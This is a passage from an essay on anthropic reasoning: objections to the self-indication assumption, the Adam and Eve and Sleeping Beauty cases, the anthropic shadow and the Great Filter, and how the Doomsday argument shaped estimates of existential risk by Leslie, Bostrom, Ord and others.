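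Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA takes this further. He imagines that physicists in the year 2100 have narrowed the candidates to two theories that fit the evidence equally well. On one, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers. On the other, it contains a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely to be true. Bostrom and Ćirković call this close to a reductio of SIA in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, their 2003 reply to Olum. Olum had accepted that the philosopher would be right if the theories really were about equally likely before anyone counted observers.

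He also suggested that they might not be. If a stranger asks you for a dollar and promises to return ten tomorrow, you will probably refuse. You will also refuse if he promises ten million, so your confidence in him must fall at least as fast as his promises grow. Perhaps a theory should likewise start out less probable in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes.

Bostrom and Ćirković reply that scientists prefer theories with fewer independent assumptions, not theories with less matter, and that cosmologists readily accept enormous universes. They also change the example so that the two universes are the same size but one is a trillion times more densely populated. The philosopher bets the physicists ten thousand dollars to one thousand on the crowded universe, and loses when the experiment favors the sparse one. Although there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the experiment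 was misleading, he still gives the sparse universe a probability of only one in a million, and he bets again. Penalizing theories for the size of their universe can't help him, since the two are equally large. A penalty for the number of observers would help, but it would also cancel SIA and so bring back the Doomsday argument.

In *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* (2002), Monton tried to rescue SIA by showing that the Doomsday argument works even for people who don't know their birth rank. The philosopher could then apply it to himself and lose his preference for the larger population, provided he knew of a property he has that equally many observers would have on either theory. McCutcheon replies that the philosopher must use the most specific description he has of himself. If the more populous theory is true, McCutcheon argues, at most one observer in a trillion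 has a most specific description that fits equally many observers on both theories, so Monton's proposal fails for nearly everyone.

SIA also has trouble when your prior gives huge populations so much weight that the expected number of observers is infinite. It then makes you certain that the actual number exceeds any given finite number.

SIA's preference for crowded universes may also conflict with what we observe. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that SIA would lead us to expect many civilisations, but searches have so far found none. These searches have covered very little of the sky, so they don't yet establish a conflict. If further searches also find none, people who accept SIA will need to explain what keeps the number of observers down.

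### Adam and Eve

The self-sampling assumption without SIA also has strange consequences. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) imagines that Adam and Eve are the only people, and that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. The serpent tells them that they can sleep together without worrying about pregnancy. He argues that a pregnancy would make them the first two of billions of people, which is extremely improbable, so the chance of pregnancy must be less than one in a billion. Given the self-sampling assumption, his reasoning is correct, however much Eve knows about human reproduction.

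In another version, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve have a foolproof way of conceiving, and they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. If the chance of a deer is normally one in ten thousand and a child would lead to two billion humans in total, Adam should be 99.999% sure that a deer will come. In a third version, the couple resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top of a deck that Adam has already shuffled, so they seem able to influence the past.

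Olum applies the same reasoning to a nearby star that has a 90% chance of exploding and doing great damage on Earth without killing everyone. If we resolved to colonise space after an explosion, which would multiply the number of future people, we could conclude that the star probably wouldn't explode. SIA removes all these effects. Exactly one Adam exists whether or not the deer comes, so he can't infer anything about the deer from the fact that he is Adam.

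Bostrom replies that Adam would have good reason to expect the deer but no power over it, and that we needn't believe the strange coincidences would have happened if someone had tried the experiment. Olum finds it easier to say that the reasoning is wrong. He seems right, because a belief that goes so strongly against known frequencies is hard to accept even if it doesn't imply magical powers. Bostrom doesn't accept the reasoning without restriction either. He prefers to narrow the reference class, so that Adam need not put himself in the same class as his distant descendants. We can do the same, which is why he and Ćirković think we can reject both SIA and the Doomsday argument.

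The Adam and Eve cases resemble the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, the probability she should give to heads is one half under the self-sampling assumption and one third under SIA.

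The philosopher Adam Elga argued for one third in 2000, and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends his argument. If the coin landed tails, Beauty has no more reason to think it is Monday than Tuesday. If she learns that it is Monday, she should give heads a probability of one half, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin that night. Heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday are therefore equally probable. This reasoning also counts against the serpent, who says that a future chance event does not keep its usual probability for someone who knows how early they live.

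### Chance events and rival theories

McCutcheon suggests applying SIA to chance events but not to rival theories about how the world works. So in McCutcheon's version of the Doomsday argument, your birth rank doesn't change a known chance of early extinction, but it can still be evidence for theories on which species like ours usually die out early.

Leslie conceded much of this in his 1996 book. He imagined a small room of people and a larger room that God would fill with ninety thousand times as many, unless two dice landed double six. Leslie agreed that if you are in the small room and know the dice are fair, you should still put the chance of double six at 1 in 36. But if you suspect the dice are loaded, being in the small room is evidence for double six.

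This compromise avoids the conclusions of both the presumptuous philosopher and the serpent. It is weak because it needs a principled difference between a theory and a chance event, and Bostrom doubted that any relevant difference exists. McCutcheon answers that a false theory of everything could never have been true, so its observers were never possible. That is plausible for fundamental physics, but less so for humanity's prospects, which depend partly on universal laws and partly on accidents that could have gone differently.

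Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, also reject the philosopher's conclusion while keeping the Doomsday argument. For an imagined reasoner called Alice, they multiply the probability that someone with exactly her memories exists by the probability that she is the one selected from all observers. In the Doomsday argument, her memories include her birth rank. Only one person can have that rank, so the probability that Alice exists is the same for every total large enough to include her. The probability of selecting her is 1/N, where N is the total number of observers, so the Doomsday shift toward smaller totals remains.

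The two factors cancel for the number of inhabited planets, so Alice can infer little more from her existence than that the universe was reasonably likely to contain at least one observer. Without the selection factor, and with vague priors of the kind Gott used, her existence alone would make her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

Brewer and colleagues justify the selection factor by imagining a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories and can't predict which of the N observers will use it. The example assumes that there will be one user however many observers exist, which Olum disputes. If each observer had the same small chance of using the program, a larger population would make it more likely that someone used it, and the factor of N would return.

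### Many small civilisations or a few large ones

*Apocalypse Now?* tries to show that the Doomsday argument works even if we accept SIA. Simpson treats civilisations as urns and their members as balls, numbered separately in each urn, and assumes we don't know how many urns there are or how many balls each holds. Someone pours all the balls together and draws one, numbered r. Balls numbered r make up a larger fraction of the total if there are many urns just big enough to contain one than if there are a few enormous urns. Drawing an r is therefore evidence for smaller civilisations.

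SIA favours a large total number of observers, but Simpson argues that this makes no difference, because a large total can come from many small civilisations as easily as from a few large ones. For a range of power-law distributions of civilisation size, he gets the same formula as Gott's forecast with the vague prior. If births continue at the present rate, the formula implies an extinction risk of about 0.2% a year, a 13% chance of extinction by 2100 and an even chance within about 700 years.

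Whether the cancellation works depends on what we hold fixed. Compare a universe whose civilisations average 200 billion members with one whose civilisations average 200 trillion. If both contain the same total number of observers, the first has a thousand times as many civilisations, and so about a thousand times as many people with your birth rank. If both contain the same number of civilisations, about equally many people have your rank in each, and under SIA your rank favours neither. Simpson's result requires the total number of observers to be independent of how large civilisations grow. The cancellation still works if the number of civilisations is independent of their size instead. That seems the more natural assumption, since the number of civilisations depends on how often intelligent life evolves and not on how long it later survives.

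Simpson also objects that SIA can make the prior absurd. If we cut off the vague prior at 10^100, SIA makes us 99% sure that our civilisation will have more than 10^98 members. But that is our estimate before we account for our birth rank. Once we do, we return to the vague prior, with totals smaller than our rank ruled out.

### What to choose instead of what to believe

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) thinks probability is the wrong tool for these cases. He works out what people should do using only the probabilities an outside observer would accept, what those people care about, and the fact that others in the same position will decide as they do.

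Suppose that every time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the greatest total gain, she should count the tails outcome twice, since she will buy two coupons if the coin landed tails, and pay up to two thirds of a pound, as if she accepted SIA. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, she should pay no more than 50p, as if she accepted only the self-sampling assumption. In both cases she agrees that the coin was fair.

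The presumptuous philosopher then looks less foolish. If he cares about everyone's total gains, he should accept enormous odds in favour of the larger universe, because vast numbers of philosophers like him will win the same bet if he is right. If he cares only about his own winnings, he should bet at even odds under one of Armstrong's definitions of selfishness, but as if SIA were true under another.

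To analyse the Doomsday argument, Armstrong offers a choice between two coupons that are equally likely to pay £1. One pays if humanity survives and becomes very numerous, and the other pays if some unrelated event happens. Someone who wants to raise average welfare should choose the second coupon, because it might pay out in a world with fewer people, where a pound adds more to the average. If humanity's total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion, and the unrelated event has a probability of one half, the second coupon is worth about 500 times as much to them. They don't think doom is any more likely than anyone else does, even though their choice looks like a bet on it. Someone who wants to raise total welfare will value the two coupons equally.

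Armstrong concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants. This helps anyone who has to choose a policy and knows what they value. But the value of a coupon doesn't settle the question for someone who only wants to know how likely humanity is to survive, unless they agree with Armstrong that there is nothing further to know.

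## The argument's influence on thinking about existential risk

The Doomsday argument can raise an estimate of extinction risk but can't supply one, so Leslie needed a starting estimate. He built one in *The End of the World* (1996), where two chapters on threats to humanity come before the two on the argument. The argument has had little visible effect on later estimates of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. It mattered more as an introduction to the wider question of how our existence can bias our evidence about danger.

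### Leslie's survey of threats

In *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review for Times Higher Education, the Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell lists the dangers that Leslie covered. They include nuclear, biological and chemical war, pollution, disease, supernovae, nanotechnology, hostile extraterrestrials and an unwillingness to rear children.

In *The end is nigh* (1996), an article published a few weeks before the book, Leslie explains how some of these risks might kill everyone. A country that started a biological war could vaccinate its own people, but the vaccine might fail. Warming could release methane from land and seabed, which would cause more warming. A particle accelerator might produce a lump of quark matter that converted everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays would already have set off such a disaster if it were possible. Leslie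 answered that the rays would produce only minute lumps high in the atmosphere, which might decay before they met enough ordinary matter to grow.

Leslie thought that tiny self-copying machines were two or three centuries away and that ordinary computers were the nearer threat. Computers helped control nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. Many people working on artificial intelligence expected computers to overtake humans within a century, and several thought it might be good if computers replaced us all. Leslie doubted that computers would ever be conscious, and if they were not, their lives would not be worth living.

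Leslie also counted some doctrines in moral philosophy among the dangers, calling them "yet another threat to our survival, assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". Many philosophers, he wrote, treat ethics as just a way of reducing conflict between whatever people exist. On that view, people who never come to exist have no right to be born, so extinction does them no wrong.

A reader could accept this concern without accepting the Doomsday argument. In *Doom soon?*, Tännsjö (1997) was sympathetic to the main point of Leslie's book but found the argument unconvincing. He also complained that Leslie had neglected the "repugnant conclusion". This is the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. It is a problem for anyone who opposes extinction on the grounds that more lives are always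 better, though there are other reasons to oppose it.

### From 5% to 40%

In the article, Leslie first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, a "guesstimate" based on the threats. After taking the Doomsday argument into account, he raised it to 40%. If the risk were the same every year, these figures would equal about 0.01% and 0.1% a year.

The argument as Leslie stated it would support a much larger increase than from 5% to 40%. He wrote that roughly one in ten of all humans so far are alive now, and that if humanity had a long future, perhaps only one in 10,000 of all humans would have lived when we did. Evidence a thousand times more probable if the end comes soon should raise the probability of an early end from 5% to 98%. A rise to 40% needs evidence only about 13 times more probable. Leslie doesn't explain the difference, but he believed that indeterminism weakens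 the argument, which may account for much of it. If so, the 40% reflects his judgement about how far to trust the argument, something he could not calculate.

Leslie is more optimistic in the book. Bracewell quotes him as inclined to call the chance of surviving the next five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". That implies a risk of at least 30%, so it doesn't strictly contradict the 40% in the article. But in the article Leslie wrote that humans may have "little more than a half chance" of surviving the same period. The book and the article came out within weeks of each other, so a gradual change of mind can't explain the difference in tone.

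Bracewell was annoyed that Leslie, after discussing so many individual risks, merely reported what he felt inclined to say. Leslie had declined to combine the risks, on the grounds that the total could not exceed 100%. Bracewell is right that they can still be combined. Five independent threats that each have a 30% chance of killing everyone give a total risk of 83%, not 150%. But the calculation needs a probability for every threat, and Leslie had only guesses for most of them.

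Leslie's later statements about the risk varied. In 1999 he wrote that humans "may well have a good chance" of surviving five more centuries, despite the argument. In *'Doom soon' scenarios*, Leslie (2002) put humanity's chance of surviving for millions of years at 80% before considering the argument, but concluded after considering it that doom soon was quite probable. He now thought biological warfare the most likely cause. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, Leslie (2010) acknowledged controversy about how to apply the principle behind the argument and concluded only that our chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high". This is a weaker claim, because humanity could stay on Earth and still last a long time. He added that we should work to make those chances as high as possible.

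### Bostrom's route to existential risk

In August 1998, Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, replied to a discussion of Leslie's book on an online mailing list. He thought the Doomsday argument was probably "the most important thing" to have happened in philosophy in a long time, and immensely relevant to transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to extend human abilities. At the time, he was researching the argument and related problems in cosmology, quantum mechanics and evolution.

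Three years later Bostrom wrote the first version of the paper that introduced his definition of existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) recommends the first two chapters of Leslie's "excellent book", which cover threats. He thinks the Doomsday argument might be sound in theory, but concludes that applying it to our actual situation would be a mistake. In his view, some of the conditions for using it are not met, chiefly because of the problem of choosing a reference class.

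Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion. In a later essay for the IEET, a technology think tank, he cited it alongside Leslie's figure of more than 30% and the astronomer Martin Rees's even odds that civilisation would survive the century. The three estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Leslie's is for extinction within 500 years, Rees's is for the loss of our present civilisation by 2100, and Bostrom's has no time limit and includes disasters that people survive.

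He kept the study of observation selection effects, which are biases in our evidence that arise because someone has to exist to have it. On the *Preprint archive* page he calls the Doomsday argument "an important test case" for theories of these effects. According to the 2002 paper, our long survival need not show that Earth is safe. Even if most Earth-like planets lose all life before intelligence evolves, any observers will find themselves on one of the exceptions.

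Bostrom also continued to accept the simulation argument, which he had recently devised. If many advanced civilisations ran large numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors, most minds like ours would be simulated. So anyone who believes they are not in a simulation should think either that civilisations almost never reach that stage or that almost none of those that do run many such simulations. Like the Doomsday argument, this argument assumes that you are a typical member of a group. But the group consists of minds with experiences like yours, so you don't have to imagine that you might have been born in the distant future.

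### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies the point about lucky planets to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists estimate these risks from how often such events have happened. But our own past cannot contain an event that would have prevented us from existing, so the paper argues that the record makes the deadliest events look rarer than they are.

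Unlike the Doomsday argument, which concerns the number of people still to come, the anthropic shadow concerns missing evidence about the past. It applies only to dangers that existed long ago, so it has no direct bearing on new weapons.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. He uses a simple model of supervolcanoes, which the following figures illustrate. Suppose there have been 30 periods, each with the same chance of an eruption, and each eruption had an even chance of ending all life. We find ten eruptions, none of them fatal. The observed rate is one eruption in three periods, but the true rate may be one in two.

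If we take our survival for granted, the higher rate makes our record about 4.3 times as probable as the lower rate does. Histories with a fatal eruption are excluded, so survivors at the higher rate would typically see eruptions in only a third of the periods. But life was about 24 times as likely to survive all 30 periods at the lower rate. Together, these favour the lower rate by about 5.5 to 1, the same ratio we would get if we tossed a coin 30 times, saw ten heads and asked whether the chance of heads was a third or a half.

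Thomas compares this with research on diet. If you seek out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, their freedom from fatal heart attacks tells you little, because you would not have found them otherwise. If you had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, it would tell you a lot. Thomas argues that a record containing only survivors is not necessarily misleading, because it also matters whether their survival was itself evidence.

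His answer is convincing if Earth is the only planet that matters. But in a universe with a vast number of planets, some would produce observers at either rate. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is still evidence for the lower rate, because more observers would exist at that rate. Someone who rejects that assumption may have a reason to keep the anthropic shadow.

### A Great Filter ahead of us

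Because we see no sign of other civilisations, Bostrom infers that there must be a "Great Filter", at least one extremely improbable step between an Earth-like planet and a civilisation that colonises space in ways we could detect. If the step is behind us, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, we may already have passed the greatest obstacle, but if it is ahead, nearly every civilisation like ours fails to reach that stage. In 2002 Bostrom thought that we could learn little from this about our prospects, since several steps in our past might be improbable enough to be the filter. He said that finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, because it would make some of those steps look easier.

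Katja Grace, a researcher on existential risk, argued that the self-indication assumption points to a filter ahead of us. Suppose that one planet in a billion produces a civilisation that colonises space. If the filter is early, one planet in a billion reaches our stage, and all of those civilisations colonise space. If it is late, one planet in a thousand reaches our stage, but only one in a million of those civilisations colonises space. We would see equally few colonists either way. But the late filter implies a million times as many civilisations at our stage, so the self-indication assumption favours it by a million to one. Even a 1% prior probability for the late filter would rise to 99.99%.

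This is awkward for anyone who adopted the self-indication assumption to escape the Doomsday argument, because the assumption now supports another bleak forecast. Grace's argument, however, depends on the absence of visible aliens, not on our birth rank. Like the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning, it also favours whichever theory has more observers. And a late filter need not mean extinction, since civilisations might survive but never colonise space, or colonise it in ways we can't detect.

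Leslie used the lack of evidence for alien civilizations differently. He thought that if intelligent life evolves easily, it would be extraordinary for ours to be the first of a million technological species, and more sensible to suppose that many came before us and destroyed themselves. This argument relies on his rule of typicality, not on the self-indication assumption, and it does not apply if intelligent life is so rare that we are alone.

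### Importance instead of birth rank

Andreas Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* (2019) starts from an idea he finds in Leslie, Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit, that we live in an unusually dangerous period. If humanity survives it, our descendants may spread through space and be safe for a very long time. People alive now would then be among the most important who ever live, because they could affect whether all those later lives happen. Mogensen measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference any action open to them could make to the total value of history, so a person can be important without succeeding.

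In his example, 10 billion people live in the dangerous period, and nobody else is as important as they are. If humanity dies out in that period, 100 billion people will have lived in total, and 10% of them will have been this important. If it survives, the total will be 100 trillion, and the share will be only 0.01%. You are therefore a thousand times more likely to be among the important people if humanity dies out, so finding that you are one of them raises a 5% prior probability of extinction to about 98%.

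Mogensen thinks that the self-indication assumption defeats Leslie's argument but not the argument from importance. The assumption favours the larger population by a thousand to one. He argues that taking into account your own place and time cancels that advantage, because exactly one person occupies them in either future. Your birth rank then adds no further evidence, but he argues that your importance does, because you can't deduce it just from the fact that you are here now.

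This last step seems to fail on his own figures. If someone occupies your place in both futures, you must be one of the first 100 billion people. In either future, ten billion of these people live in the dangerous period, so your chance of being one of them is 10%. Learning that you are important therefore favours neither future, and the self-indication assumption cancels Mogensen's argument just as it cancels Leslie's. Both arguments still work for people who accept only the self-sampling assumption.

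You can escape Mogensen's argument in another way, since you can be much less sure of your importance than of your birth rank. He considers the possibility that the risk of extinction never falls, which would make our position ordinary. But a constant risk of 15% a century would make extinction more likely than not within 450 years. He leans instead towards the view that we have very little power over the distant future. Leslie thought the Doomsday argument should make us work harder against threats to humanity, whereas Mogensen's way out might make that work a lower priority, though he says he isn't sure it would.

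### Published estimates of the risk

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a chapter by Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024, first published in 2020), reviews 67 published estimates of existential and related risks. They grouped the Doomsday argument with the simulation and Great Filter arguments and rated the group very low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness to policymakers. It scored high only for accessibility, since anyone can apply these arguments without data or a research team. Beard and colleagues note that versions of the Doomsday argument have produced estimates ranging from a risk below 2.5% over 5,100 years to a 20% risk over the next century. Researchers could show how such results vary with their assumptions, but seldom do.

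They still think the argument is useful for setting a prior probability, which matters more than usual when there is so little evidence to revise it. They cite Leslie as an example, though in his 1996 article he started with the threats and applied the argument afterwards. The order doesn't affect the result as long as nobody counts the same evidence twice.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He gave a personal estimate for each threat, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reproduces his warning that these show only the right order of magnitude. According to Thomas, Ord accepts that the anthropic shadow biases the historical record. Adding the Doomsday argument would change his estimate far more. If the whole one in six were a risk of extinction, and a hundred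 times as many people would ever live if humanity survived, the argument would raise the risk to 95%. The smaller shift that Leslie made in 1996 would raise it to about 72%.

The argument still had defenders and users in 2026, including Brewer and colleagues, and Bischoff in Scientific American. Unlike Leslie, neither Bischoff nor Brewer's group started by assessing particular threats.
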